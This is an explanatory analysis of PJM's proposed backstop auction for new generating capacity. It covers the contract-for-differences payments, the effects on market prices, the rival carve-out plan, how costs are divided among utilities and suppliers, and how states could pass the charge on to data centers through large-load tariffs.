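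The terms suit uprates, restarted plants and many batteries better than new gas plants. These projects tend to cost less per megawatt and can open sooner, so they get more years of payments. The companies best placed to build a new gas plant under these terms can finance construction from their own balance sheets or have already sold the plant's energy to someone else.

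## How the auction fits beside the existing capacity market

PJM would hold the backstop auction separately from its base auctions, but the winning plants would also have to sell their capacity in the regular market. The table compares the July 2026 base auction with the backstop auction that PJM filed the same month. The October amendment changes only the last term in the table, by using newer figures to decide which areas owe money.

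| | Base auction | Backstop auction |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | PJM, for load-serving entities | PJM, for load-serving entities |
| Eligible sellers | Existing and new supply | New supply, in service by June 1, 2032 |
| Term | One delivery year | Up to 15 years, ending in May 2043 |
| Pricing rule | One clearing price for all sellers in an area | Each winner's own bid |
| Price limit | $325 per megawatt-day | $555 per megawatt-day, averaged over all winners |
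| Location | Higher prices in areas that can't import enough | Makes no difference |
| Who pays | Load-serving entities throughout the market, by share of peak demand | Load-serving entities in areas where large loads are growing |

Prices in a base auction can vary widely by location. In the auction for 2025/2026, the last before the price collar, capacity in the Baltimore area cost $466.35 per megawatt-day, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment to FERC on PJM Pricing Proposal* (2026). In most of the region it cost $269.92.

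### How the contract for differences works

The backstop contract is a contract for differences, like those in New Jersey's 2011 law. The winner of the backstop auction offers its capacity at $0 in the regular capacity auctions and receives the clearing price like other sellers. PJM then tops up that price, or takes back the excess, so that the winner ends up with the price it bid in the backstop auction.

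The $0 offer makes sure the plant's capacity sells. If an owner with a $400 contract offered its capacity at $400 in a base auction that cleared at $325, the capacity would not sell, and PJM would be as short as before. The owner has no reason to object to offering at $0, because the contract brings its income to $400 whatever the market pays.

PJM's June proposal illustrates both directions with a 100 MW plant that bid $400. The July filing kept the same method.

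| Daily amounts | Market price of $300 | Market price of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the regular auction | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Contract payment | $10,000 to the owner | $10,000 from the owner |
| Owner's total | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If a 500 MW plant had a contract at $500 per megawatt-day and the capacity market price were $325, PJM would pay the plant the $175 difference, or about $31.9 million a year, on top of its market revenue.

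PJM collects the top-up from the load-serving entities that hold a backstop obligation and credits any refund to them. It subtracts the refunds from the top-ups across all the winning plants before billing them. In an example from PJM's late August presentation, one plant owes $50,000 a day while two others are due $100,000 and $40,000, so the load-serving entities together pay $90,000 a day.

Refunds will probably be rare. While the collar keeps the market price at or below about $325, only a plant that bid less than that could owe one. When the collar ends, the maximum price on the demand curve could return to around $555, which is also the limit on the average winning bid. If the winning bids come close to that limit, the top-up would disappear only if the market price reached its maximum. Customers would get more protection if bids came in well below $555, or if PJM's market redesign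 allowed higher prices.

### Which part of the cost everyone shares

The backstop charge covers only the difference between the contract price and the market price. PJM recovers the market price from all load-serving entities in the market through the ordinary capacity bill. For a plant with a $500 contract and a market price of $325, 65 percent of the owner's revenue comes through the ordinary bill.

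PJM bought about 138,000 MW in its July base auction, according to EUCI's *Facing economic capacity and regulatory pressures PJM offers new policies*. Filling the whole 6,831 MW shortfall would add about 5 percent. A supplier that serves only households and now pays for 1,000 MW at $325 per MW-day would have to pay for about 50 MW more, or $5.9 million a year.

With the new plants, the household supplier's bill would rise even if the states passed every dollar of the backstop charge on to data centers. That increase is not necessarily a subsidy for data centers. During the shortage, the supplier has been paying for only about 95 percent of the capacity its customers need, because PJM could not buy the rest. Once the plants were available, it would pay for the full amount and get the reserves that go with it.

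### Which market price counts

A plant can sell capacity for the same delivery year in several regular auctions, so PJM compares the contract price with the average price the plant received, weighted by megawatts. As a small side effect, a later sale at a lower price reduces the refund the plant owes. In one of PJM's examples, a plant with 50 MW under contract at $200 sells all of it in the base auction at $250, then sells one extra megawatt in a later auction at $75. The later sale lowers the plant's average price to $246.57 and its daily refund from $2,500 to $2,328. Together, the $75 from the sale and the smaller refund leave the owner $246.57 a day better off.

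The timing of the auctions matters more, because PJM counts only capacity auctions that it holds after the backstop auction. The base auction for 2028/2029 has already taken place, so a plant that opens that year could sell only in the smaller follow-up auctions. Under the October schedule, the same would be true for a plant that opens in 2029/2030 if PJM holds that year's base auction in December 2026 as planned.

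If the follow-up price were $75, as in PJM's example, the top-up for the 500 MW plant would be $77.6 million a year instead of $31.9 million. The owner's income would stay the same, but the suppliers with backstop obligations would pay much more of it. Follow-up prices could also be high if PJM is still short of capacity.

PJM uses the market price in the plant's own area, so a developer earns the same contract price wherever it builds. A high local price therefore gives it no extra reason to build where capacity is scarce. PJM also ignores location when it picks the winners, which adds to the problem.

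It also means the contracts don't fully protect suppliers in expensive areas. At the 2025/2026 prices, a supplier in the Baltimore area would pay $466.35 for a megawatt of capacity. If its backstop charge came from a plant contracted at $400 in a cheaper part of the region, it would owe another $130.08, for a total of $596.43. The problem disappears when every area clears at the same cap, as in July 2026, but it could return after the collar ends.

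### When the new plants would lower the market price

Adding supply at $0 normally lowers the clearing price for all customers and cuts the revenue of existing plants, but it may do neither while PJM is this short of capacity. The price on the current demand curve stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99 percent of the reliability requirement, so the first few thousand megawatts reduce the shortfall without lowering the price.

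The table shows roughly what would have happened in the July 2026 base auction if more supply had been offered at $0. It assumes that all other offers stayed the same and that the curve is straight between its fixed points.

| Capacity added | Supply as a share of the requirement | Price with the $325 cap | Price without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | $325 | $555 |
| 5,300 MW | 99% | $325 | $555 |
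| 6,831 MW (the full July target) | 100% | $325 | $444 |
| 9,100 MW | 101.5% | $278 | $278 |

With the cap in place, even buying the full amount would not have lowered the price. The auction for 2026/2027 is good evidence of this, because PJM bought slightly more than it needed and the price still hit the cap.

Without the cap, the full purchase would have lowered the price by $111, costing the owner of an existing 1,000 MW plant about $40.5 million a year. Customers as a group would have saved much more than the new capacity cost, since a drop of only $25 on the 138,000 MW they were already buying would pay for 6,831 MW of new capacity at $500. The lower price would benefit everyone who buys capacity, including suppliers that pay no backstop charge.

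The delay to 2027 makes the prices without a cap more relevant. Under the July schedule, the new plants could have affected the base auction for 2029/2030, the last one under the collar. Now the first auction they could affect is the one for 2030/2031, unless PJM postpones the 2029/2030 auction. The cap will have expired by then unless PJM extends it again, and PJM may also have changed the demand curve.

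The effect also depends on how quickly demand grows while developers are building the plants. If PJM would otherwise be short by more than about 8,400 MW, the price would stay at its maximum even after 6,831 MW of new plants had opened. The purchase would still make blackouts less likely, but it would not save other customers any money on their existing capacity. A shortfall that large could easily happen, since PJM expects a gap of as much as 50 to 60 GW within a decade.

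A much smaller purchase could have a large effect on the price if the market is close to balance. If lower forecasts reduced the shortfall to 630 MW, the Jefferies estimate that Howland reported, supply would already meet about 99.6 percent of the requirement. Without a cap, buying the last 630 MW would lower the price by about $45, more than four times as much per megawatt as the full purchase in the table.

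Existing plants would lose the most capacity revenue if PJM bought too much. Suppose it buys 6,831 MW, but so many data centers fail to open that supply would have reached 101.5 percent of the requirement without the new plants. Adding them would raise supply to almost 106 percent, where the price on the demand curve is zero.

Some owners would close their plants before the price fell that far, since a gas plant needs roughly $130 to $149 per megawatt-day to stay open. The new plants would stay open because their contracts protect them from low prices. At a market price of $140, the top-up on a $500 contract would be $360 per megawatt-day. Customers would then pay for expensive new plants to replace cheaper old ones.

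### Taking data centers out of the capacity market

PJM considered keeping the winning plants and a matching amount of demand out of the regular auctions. It concluded in June that this carve-out would cost both the large loads and everyone else about as much as its own plan would.

The arithmetic supports PJM. If the market is 6,831 MW short and PJM buys that much new supply, it can close the gap by adding the supply to the market or by letting the new plants serve 6,831 MW of demand outside it. Either way, the market has enough supply for the customers who remain in it.

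PJM objected to a carve-out mainly because it would begin to separate large loads from other customers. That would set a new direction for the whole capacity market, a kind of decision PJM wanted to leave to its broader redesign. PJM also wanted to change the existing rules as little as possible for an auction it intends to hold once.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor, prefers a much broader exclusion. Its June plan would have removed all forecast data center demand from the base auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, so that the only data center demand left came from sites already running on June 1, 2026. PJM has since held the first of those auctions with the forecast demand included.

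Under the monitor's plan, each new data center of 5 MW or more would need a 15-year contract with a new power plant. It could arrange the contract itself or get one through a separate auction, which PJM could repeat when needed. A data center without a contract would have to accept being cut off when power is short.

The data centers would stay out of the capacity market only until their plants were running. Each data center and its plant would then join the base auctions, with the plant offering its capacity at $0 under a contract for differences. The monitor would therefore use much the same payment method as PJM. But each plant would enter with the demand it was built to serve, including reserves, so the price for other customers should barely change.

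The market monitor's February plan, *Proposed backstop auction design V2* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), had applied the same principle to utilities. They could build plants for data centers themselves, as long as this did not affect the capacity market's prices.

The monitor argues that leaving new data centers in the base auctions makes other customers pay for them "by definition". How much removing them would save depends heavily on the price cap. PJM forecast that growth in large loads between the summers of 2026 and 2028 would require about 8,490 MW of capacity. Without that demand, the July auction would have had a surplus of about 1,660 MW instead of a shortfall, and the price would have been roughly $310 to $320 per megawatt-day. That is only slightly below the actual price of $325, but about $240 below the $555 that PJM would have paid without a cap.

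The first comparison is consistent with the argument PJM's board made in January against removing large loads. Costs would shift to existing customers because the same power plants would still sell their capacity, but fewer customers would share the cost. On the July figures, the remaining customers would have paid about the same or slightly more, but they would have had full reserves.

The monitor's plan could save them more than the amount calculated here. It would also exclude data centers that PJM had expected by the summer of 2026 but that had not opened by June 1. It would replace the price collar with a cap and no floor, and the cap would be based on the monitor's own estimate of the revenue a new gas turbine needs from the capacity market.

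The carve-out protects other customers only if PJM can cut off data centers that don't have their own supply. Otherwise, those data centers would draw on everyone else's reserves without paying for capacity. FERC's rejection of PJM's own curtailment plan makes the monitor's proposal harder to carry out. If that obstacle can be overcome, the monitor's proposal is better for the years before new plants open, because data centers without new supply would bear the shortage, which all customers would share under PJM's design.

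### The effect on ordinary investment

Through May 2030, the collar limits the price existing plants receive to about $325 per megawatt-day, and they sell their capacity one year at a time. Winners of the backstop auction could receive $500 or more for up to 15 years. Owners of existing plants complain that this discourages ordinary investment, because it limits what they can earn while guaranteeing income to the new plants they will compete with.

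The complaint about capped prices predates the backstop auction. In March 2025, America's Power (2025), a trade group for coal power, told FERC that the original price collar would weaken incentives to keep plants running, invest in them and keep new projects in the connection queue.

When PJM extended the collar in 2026, it responded to such concerns by arguing that capped prices would still give existing plants an incentive to stay open while protecting customers from paying more than necessary (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026).

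PJM is probably right about most gas plants, because the cap is more than twice what it typically costs to keep one open. For example, if a 500 MW plant needed a $60 million overhaul to run for another five years, the overhaul would cost about $66 per megawatt-day over that period. Adding $149 for the plant's other avoidable costs brings the total to $215, so the owner would have a good reason to go ahead at $325. Some older coal plants may cost more to maintain.

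The complaint is stronger for new plants. A developer that could almost justify building at ordinary market prices now has a reason to wait for a long contract. The October delay makes this worse. If the July rule excluding projects that already have a capacity commitment still applies in March, a developer that sells one year of capacity in the December base auction would lose its chance at a contract of up to 15 years.

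Owners of existing plants can bid an expansion or a rebuilt plant, but not a repair that keeps an old plant open, even if the repair would preserve capacity for far less than a new plant costs. The owner of a plant that might close still receives only the market price, while PJM may be paying much more to replace that plant.

PJM itself used to worry about policies that add supply to the auctions regardless of price. Its *Response to IMM 25/26 BRA Report* (2024) opposed a requirement to include plants that were staying open temporarily under special reliability contracts, warning that the extra supply could push prices down just when the region needed new capacity. The backstop plants are themselves new capacity, but offering them at $0 could still lower the price for developers without contracts, much as including the old plants would.

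PJM defends the backstop auction by saying it will happen only once. It says the region needs new supply now, and it plans to address investment incentives more broadly in its market redesign. Holding a single auction limits the damage, since even the full purchase would be less than 5 percent of the reliability requirement. However, the winning plants would keep offering that capacity at $0 until 2043, and other investors would have to account for it throughout that period.

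Developers also have reason to doubt that there will be only one auction. PJM has already extended its temporary price collar once, and the capacity gap it expects is seven to nine times the size of the planned purchase. A developer that expects a second backstop auction may put off building, which would make another shortage, and therefore another auction, more likely.

Lahvis and colleagues, writing for New Jersey's utility regulator, concluded that one-year prices alone don't attract enough investment and that the market may need longer commitments. They also warned that PJM must limit the risk these commitments create for existing ratepayers. If they are right, PJM will need to offer long contracts in its redesigned market too. Opening those contracts to ordinary investors would do more to answer the complaint than promising never to hold another backstop auction.

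## How the cost is divided among utilities and suppliers

PJM collects the top-up payments in two steps. It first divides each day's total among areas, most of which are the territory of one distribution utility, and then divides each area's share among the load-serving entities that supply power there. PJM does not bill data centers directly. The October amendment appears to keep both steps but changes how PJM calculates an area's share.

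### From PJM to the supplier

PJM's late August presentation continues the example in which suppliers together owe $90,000 a day:

| Area | Share of the purchase | Area's charge | Supplier | Backstop obligation | Supplier's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 MW (22.5%) | $20,250 | AA | 400 MW | $18,000 |
| A | | | BB | 50 MW | $2,250 |
| B | 1,000 MW (50%) | $45,000 | CC | 600 MW | $30,000 |
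| B | | | DD | 300 MW | $15,000 |
| C | 550 MW (27.5%) | $24,750 | EE | 600 MW | $24,750 |

Of every dollar, 22.5 cents goes to area A. Supplier AA pays 20 cents of that and BB pays 2.5 cents.

The distribution utility decides how to split its area's charge among suppliers. It uses PJM's software to enter each supplier's backstop obligation in megawatts, much as it already reports customers' shares of peak demand. It can update the figures daily, so when a data center changes supplier, the charge can move to the new one.

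The obligations determine only each supplier's share of the area's cost. In area B, the utility has assigned 900 of 1,000 MW, but the suppliers still owe the full $45,000. If the utility assigned just 100 MW, to the supplier of the only data center that had opened, that supplier would apparently owe all $45,000, or $450 per megawatt a day instead of the $50 in PJM's example.

The company that forecasts data center demand may not be the one that pays the resulting cost. In Ohio, for instance, a data center can buy power from a competing supplier. The local utility's forecast then determines the area's share of the cost, but the supplier is billed.

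PJM's part ends there because the states control retail rates. In its July 27 letter, PJM's board acknowledged that "state action will be essential".

### Large loads and the registry

In January, PJM's board set the threshold for large loads at 50 MW. A site drawing that much power uses about as much electricity as 40,000 average American homes.

On August 13, PJM followed up with a filing on large loads and its plan to curtail them in emergencies (PJM, 2026). FERC rejected the curtailment plan on October 9 but accepted a tariff definition of "Large Load" and a registry of such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). The registry uses the tariff definition rather than the board's January figure.

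Any size threshold misses some demand from smaller data centers. With a 50 MW threshold, three 40 MW data centers would need as much capacity as one 120 MW site, but none would count. The market monitor's rival plan would have set the threshold at 5 MW, which would have captured most of the missed demand but required tracking many more customers.

Distribution utilities must supply the information for the registry. PJM wanted it for better demand forecasts, the division of the backstop cost and the curtailment plan. It also promised to share the data with state authorities and, where confidentiality rules allow, with the public. Sharing it with the states could matter a good deal for the backstop charge, because a regulator that wants to bill data centers has to know which ones are new and who supplies them.

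### The July formula

In July, PJM based the shares on an older set of figures. Utilities can ask PJM to add large new customers to its demand forecast when its statistical model would miss them. PJM used the additions it had accepted in its January 2026 forecast:

area's share = (large-load additions forecast for summer 2028 − additions forecast for summer 2026) ÷ the same difference for all areas

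PJM would apply the formula after the deductions and opt-outs, and the shares would then stay the same through May 2043.

Ordinary growth from homes, shops and smaller factories does not enter the formula. Neither do data centers that PJM already expected by summer 2026.

The choice of 2026 as the starting point produces some odd results in Virginia:

| Area in Dominion's zone | Additions forecast for 2026 | Additions forecast for 2028 | Growth | Share of the cost |
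|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion's own territory | 4,386 MW | 5,369 MW | 983 MW | 10.9% |
| Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative | 1,995 MW | 3,718 MW | 1,722 MW | 19.1% |

Dominion has more of these large loads than any other area, but the cooperative would pay nearly twice as much as Dominion. Across the region, the formula exempts 10,524 MW of large loads that PJM expected by 2026 and charges areas for the 9,033 MW expected over the next two years.

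There is a decent case for starting in 2026. The capacity auction for 2026/2027 bought slightly more than PJM needed and the next two fell well short, so growth after that summer pushed the region into a shortage. But that growth caused a shortage only because earlier data centers had used up the spare capacity. Under this formula, an area owes nothing for a data center that opened in 2025, even though that data center uses the same reserves as one that opens in 2028.

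### The household fallback

If a distribution utility assigns no backstop obligations, PJM still has to collect the money. Under the July rules, it would charge every load-serving entity in the area, including suppliers that serve only households, according to its customers' share of peak demand.

In a hypothetical area with a peak of 5,000 MW, new data centers account for 500 MW and the backstop charge is $50 million a year. If the utility assigns all the obligations to the data centers' suppliers, those suppliers owe the full $50 million. Under the fallback, they owe $5 million and other customers' suppliers owe the remaining $45 million. A household that adds 3 kilowatts to the peak would then pay about $30 a year if its supplier passed on the whole charge.

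Under the fallback, data centers therefore pay less when a state does nothing. In the example, they save $45 million if the utility commission takes an extra year to write its rules.

In its summary of the board's decision, PJM conceded that without state rules it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". The board wrote in its cover letter that, as a fallback, PJM would use peak shares together with the large-load additions in the 2028/2029 forecast, which suggests that suppliers of data centers might pay more than their peak share. The summary and the August presentation mention only existing measures of each supplier's demand or capacity obligation, so PJM seems to have dropped the large-load additions from the fallback.

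PJM could have chosen a better default by charging the suppliers that serve registered large loads. Because PJM bills suppliers, it could do this without setting retail rates. It would need to know which supplier serves each site, and it could require utilities to report that in the registry. Suppliers that serve households would then pay only in areas with no large loads.

### What FERC questioned

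In its order of September 29, in docket ER26-3380, FERC accepted the filing containing the July formula, suspended it for five months and set up a paper hearing, an exchange of written arguments, on three matters that included cost allocation. In general, a suspension with a hearing means that FERC is not yet satisfied that a proposal is "just and reasonable", the legal test for wholesale rates, but has not made a final ruling that it fails the test.

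Troutman Energy Report adds that FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed the concerns in the order. PJM did so in October. It replaced the 2026 forecast with the actual peak, told utilities to report only firm growth and removed the opt-out for municipal utilities and cooperatives. These changes suggest that FERC had doubts about charging areas based on uncertain forecasts and letting some areas avoid the charge, though PJM may have had other reasons for some of the changes.

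The Energy Department read the order as a call to protect ratepayers and urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). In its filing at FERC, the department said PJM should be able to track continuously whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). This would help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them. PJM's October changes include a new count of large loads before bidding opens, but apparently no adjustment of the areas' shares afterward.

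### The October formula

The amended formula measures growth from what customers actually used in summer 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines:

area's share = firm large-load growth from the actual summer 2026 peak to the 2028/2029 forecast ÷ the same growth for all areas

"Firm" presumably means that the customer has made a commitment, such as a signed service agreement, which the White House and the governors had asked for in January. PJM Inside Lines also says the division depends on each zone's "contribution to load growth". That phrase could include ordinary growth, but the article says the purpose is to charge the large loads behind the shortage, so ordinary growth most likely still doesn't count.

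Using the actual peak closes a loophole that would let areas avoid paying for data centers that open late. Suppose PJM expected a 300 MW data center to open by summer 2026, but it opened in 2027. The July formula would already include it in the starting figure, so its area would pay nothing for it. The October formula would count it as 300 MW of growth.

The amendment probably keeps the household fallback. PJM Inside Lines lists the amendment's changes, down to the rules for correcting a bidder's paperwork, and does not mention removing the fallback. Analysts at Jefferies also still thought residential customers could end up paying if PJM bought too much.

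### Three zones under both formulas

The following zones are invented. Zone A has many data centers, some behind schedule. Zone B has many proposed data centers, most without firm commitments. Zone C is growing quickly, but mostly because of new homes and small businesses.

| | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, 2026 to 2028 | 100 MW | 100 MW | 700 MW |
| Large loads forecast for summer 2026 | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW |
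| Large loads at the actual 2026 peak | 800 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW |
| Original forecast of large loads for 2028 | 1,500 MW | 1,600 MW | 100 MW |
| Firm forecast of large loads for 2028 | 1,400 MW | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| Growth and share, July formula | 500 MW, 25% | 1,400 MW, 70% | 100 MW, 5% |
| Growth and share, October formula | 600 MW, 60% | 300 MW, 30% | 100 MW, 10% |

Zone B benefits the most from the October formula because 1,100 MW of speculative data centers drop out of its forecast. Zone A's share more than doubles because its late data centers now count as growth and it takes over much of what zone B no longer owes. Zone C's share doubles even though nothing there has changed.

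The zones' payments also depend on how much PJM buys. In this example, PJM would have bought 2,000 MW in July, and the average top-up is $175 per megawatt-day. The firm forecast for 2028 is 1,200 MW lower than the original, which reduces the shortfall by about 1,128 MW of accredited capacity and cuts the purchase to about 872 MW.

| Yearly charge | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| July formula, 2,000 MW | $31.9 million | $89.4 million | $6.4 million |
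| October formula, 2,000 MW | $76.7 million | $38.3 million | $12.8 million |
| October formula, 872 MW | $33.4 million | $16.7 million | $5.6 million |

With the smaller purchase, zone A pays only slightly more than before and zone C pays slightly less. Most of the cost reduction in October would come from PJM buying less, and the new formula mainly affects how that reduction is divided.

Zone C benefits under both versions. If PJM had counted all growth in July, the zone would have owed about 28 percent of the cost instead of 5 percent. The exemption is hard to defend on engineering grounds, since 700 MW of new homes needs as much capacity as 700 MW of data centers if both draw it when supply is short. The reason for it is political, because the governors and the White House asked for an auction that data centers would pay for, and billing a zone for its new houses would have broken that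 promise.

Under the October formula, a utility can also raise the other utilities' shares by underreporting its firm growth. If zone B's utility reported only 100 MW of firm growth instead of 300, its share would fall from 30 to 12.5 percent and zone A's would rise from 60 to 75 percent. The purchase would also shrink, which would hide some of the damage. PJM could compare the utilities' reports with the registry, but a utility has a lot of room to argue about whether a project is firm.

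### Who wants what

The dispute is over who pays when a forecast is wrong. Hardly anyone in the debate says households should pay. PJM's board wrote that the federal government, the states and the large customers themselves had all emphasized that new large loads should bear the costs they cause.

Technology companies and several utilities wanted to avoid the problem by dividing the cost without a forecast. Under the Data Center Coalition's voluntary plan, suppliers would have billed their large customers for the capacity ordered, Utility Dive reported. A supplier that ordered nothing would presumably have owed nothing. The plan won more than two-thirds of PJM members' sector-weighted vote, but the board rejected it.

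The consulting firm ICF concluded that the October revision reduces the utilities' risks, according to Howland. That makes sense for a utility with many doubtful projects, such as the one in zone B, but a utility in zone A's position might disagree.

Publicly owned utilities lost their opt-out in October. Without it, they would have to find a way to bill the large loads responsible or spread the cost over all their customers. The American Public Power Association supports the principle behind the charge. Its president, Scott Corwin, took part in a White House event on July 23 where public power utilities reaffirmed their commitment to protecting customers from the cost of infrastructure for data centers.

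Consumer advocates were the most skeptical of PJM's approach. In comments on a March draft, the Joint Consumer Advocates objected that existing customers would pay for data centers they had nothing to do with, and that PJM would have to judge whether each data center planned to bring its own generation or accept curtailment. The July and October versions rely more on signed documents, which partly addresses the second objection. The first objection still applies wherever the fallback is used.

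### Shares fixed until 2043

The July shares would have lasted for the whole 15-year term, and PJM's list of October changes doesn't include a shorter period. The charge can move overnight from one supplier to another within an area, but it could not move between areas until the last contract ended.

PJM expects new large loads to add about 70 GW of demand by 2038. The July formula would have used only 9 GW of that growth, about 13 percent, to divide a cost that runs to 2043. If a developer built a 2,000 MW campus in zone C in 2031, the zone's share would stay at 5 or 10 percent, even though the campus would rely on the same plants as other customers. An area with no share in 2026 could later become the industry's main location and never pay a backstop charge.

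PJM's board had a partial answer to this in July. It planned to leave new large loads beyond the 2028/2029 forecast out of future capacity auctions until they brought enough new supply. Until then, PJM could have required them to cut demand first in an emergency. FERC rejected the curtailment plan, so a latecomer left out of the auctions could still draw on reserves that others had paid for.

An alternative is to recalculate the shares each year from the large loads actually running. This would assign the cost to the zones where data centers operate, but it would also reward bad forecasting. Suppose PJM bought 2,000 MW based on the July forecasts and only the firm projects opened. Zone B accounted for 70 percent of the forecast growth behind the purchase, but a yearly recalculation would cut its share to 30 percent. Zone A would then pay for much of the capacity PJM had bought for data centers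 that never opened in zone B. Fixed shares keep that cost in the area whose utility made the mistake, although the utility's customers may have to pay it.

PJM could avoid the worst problems of both approaches by keeping the original shares as a baseline, charging large loads that arrive later without their own supply, and using the money to reduce what the original areas owe. The registry would identify the loads to charge if it included the kind of tracking the Energy Department asked for.

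## How states pass the charge on to data centers

PJM bills only suppliers for the backstop purchase. To make data centers pay for it, a state must tell each distribution utility how to assign the backstop obligations to suppliers and ensure that the suppliers' charges reach the data centers' bills. PJM's board promised in July to apply a state's instructions on assigning the obligations if the distribution utility reports them. PJM doesn't control whether the charges reach the data centers' bills, and how hard that is for a state to ensure depends on who sells the power.

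### States where the utility supplies the power

Dominion owns both power plants and wires in Virginia and sells power to most customers in its territory. PJM bills Dominion for those customers, and Dominion asks its regulator, the State Corporation Commission, to let it recover the money. The commission decides how much each class of customers pays. Indiana and West Virginia also have utilities of this kind.

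One commission regulates every step between PJM's bill and the customer's. If it decides that data centers should pay a $20 million backstop charge, the utility adds the charge to the data centers' rates, and no other company has to cooperate.

### States where customers choose a supplier

In Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania, customers can buy power from competing companies, and the distribution utility only delivers it. The Energy Association of Pennsylvania told state senators in April that customers in the state pay separately for distribution, transmission and generation supply (EAP 2026). Generation supply includes capacity costs and the backstop charge. The state commission has less control over that part of the bill. It approves how a utility buys power for customers who haven't picked a supplier, but it doesn't set the price in a private contract between a supplier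 and a data center.

Suppose a supplier serves one large data center and many households, and PJM charges it $10 million a year because of the data center. If the contract lets the supplier pass on new PJM charges, the data center pays. If the data center signed a fixed-price contract before the auction was proposed, the supplier may have to absorb the $10 million or try to recover it from its other customers. Competition limits how much it can recover, because households can switch to a supplier that serves no data centers. The commission can't guarantee that the outcome will be fair, although it may well be.

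Suppliers have a strong reason to write the charge into new contracts. Under the July rules, a supplier must post $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt of backstop obligation, and it will probably want similar security from the data center.

Collecting the charge through the distribution utility would be more reliable, since a data center that changes suppliers still uses the same wires. The utility could bill the data centers and credit their suppliers, who owe the money to PJM. Virginia has a partial precedent, because most new large customers who buy from a competing supplier must still pay Dominion a minimum charge for generation. The commission reasoned that Dominion has to build enough plants to serve those customers if they come back. That reasoning doesn't directly apply in Ohio or Pennsylvania, where distribution utilities don't plan power plants for these customers, so those states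 may need new laws.

The Maryland Governor's Office (2026) asked PJM in April to charge new data centers directly, except in states such as Virginia that already have a rate class for large loads. PJM's board replied in its July letter that it has no jurisdiction to do so. Maryland's second choice was to charge only suppliers that serve new data centers, and PJM's July rules allow this if the state gives the instruction.

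### The data states need

A commission can't bill data centers for the purchase unless it knows which sites contributed to it. Bruce (2026) made this case in a June letter, *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation*, on behalf of PJM's industrial customers, Pennsylvania's consumer advocate and the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois. These groups wanted PJM to record each new large load's location, size, supplier, financial commitments and startup schedule. They also wanted PJM's invoices to show the backstop charge on a separate line, with a subaccount for every large customer.

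PJM addressed the first request with its registry of large loads. The board also promised to share billing data with the states, but its letter doesn't mention customer subaccounts. Without them, a supplier serving five data centers would receive one charge, and the commission would have to work out each site's share, which would be tedious but possible if the registry is accurate.

Some PJM zones cross state lines, so in March the PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026) asked PJM to make costs traceable to each state's part of a zone. Otherwise, a state commission could write a sound rule but not know how much of the charge it applied to. PJM's July design largely solves this problem by dividing the cost among smaller areas, such as AEP's territory in Ohio.

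### What a large-load tariff contains

A retail tariff is the set of rates and terms that a commission approves for a utility. Tariffs for large loads usually combine several protections:

- A separate rate class lets the commission assign a cost to large customers without changing anyone else's rates.
- A minimum payment, often called take-or-pay, makes the customer pay for most of the power capacity it reserved even if it uses less.
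- A long contract keeps those payments going while the utility recovers what it spent.
- An exit fee replaces some or all of the remaining payments if the customer leaves early.
- Collateral gives the utility something to collect if the customer can't pay.

The table compares terms from three states. Ohio's commission ordered the terms for AEP Ohio in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created the GS-5 rate class for Dominion. The Pennsylvania PUC's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) contains a statewide model tariff.

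| | AEP Ohio | Dominion (Virginia) | Pennsylvania model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more that run at an average of at least 75% of their peak | New customers of 50 MW or more, or nearby customers totaling 100 MW |
| Contract | Up to 12 years, including up to 4 of gradual startup | 14 years, including up to 4 of startup | At least 5 years, after any startup period |
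| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for distribution and transmission, 60% for generation | 80% of reserved capacity |
| Exit fee | 3 years of minimum payments | Minimum payments for the rest of the contract | Unrecovered grid costs or up to 5 years of minimum payments, whichever is greater |
| Collateral | Required unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for good credit | Enough to cover connection and grid upgrades |

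AEP Ohio calculates the minimum payment by applying the percentage to the customer's reserved capacity or to its highest monthly demand over the previous 11 months, Utility Dive reported. The maximum under the older tariff was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. AEP, the utility's parent company, says the plan gives small and mid-sized data centers more flexibility.

Dominion's collateral requirement is large enough to deter a speculative project. A 300 MW data center would have to post $450 million, or $135 million with the maximum credit discount, and Dominion would release one-fourteenth of the requirement each year. In Pennsylvania, the utility must set the amount based on what it spends on the grid for the customer, so a data center next to a strong transmission line might post very little.

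### Why these tariffs don't yet cover the backstop charge

All three tariffs mainly protect other customers from paying for wires and substations that a data center doesn't end up using. Ohio's commission acted because AEP Ohio had to build a lot of transmission for data centers. Pennsylvania's exit fee and collateral are based on connection and upgrade costs. The model tariff contains no backstop charge, and the Ohio and Virginia orders came before the governors asked for the auction.

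Virginia's tariff comes closest because it has a minimum payment for generation, but the commission agreed to exclude the cost of PJM capacity from that minimum. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary capacity, since Dominion can buy less of it after a customer's demand falls. The backstop charge would not fall with a data center's demand, because PJM would fix the area's share until 2043. Virginia would have to treat it more like the cost of a power plant that Dominion had already built.

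A second gap comes from market-based rates, which many large customers use. Some Dominion rate schedules let data centers pay PJM's market prices for generation instead of the utility's own costs. The backstop charge is added on top of the market price, so a schedule that passes through only the market price might not collect it. The commission would need to add the charge to those schedules too.

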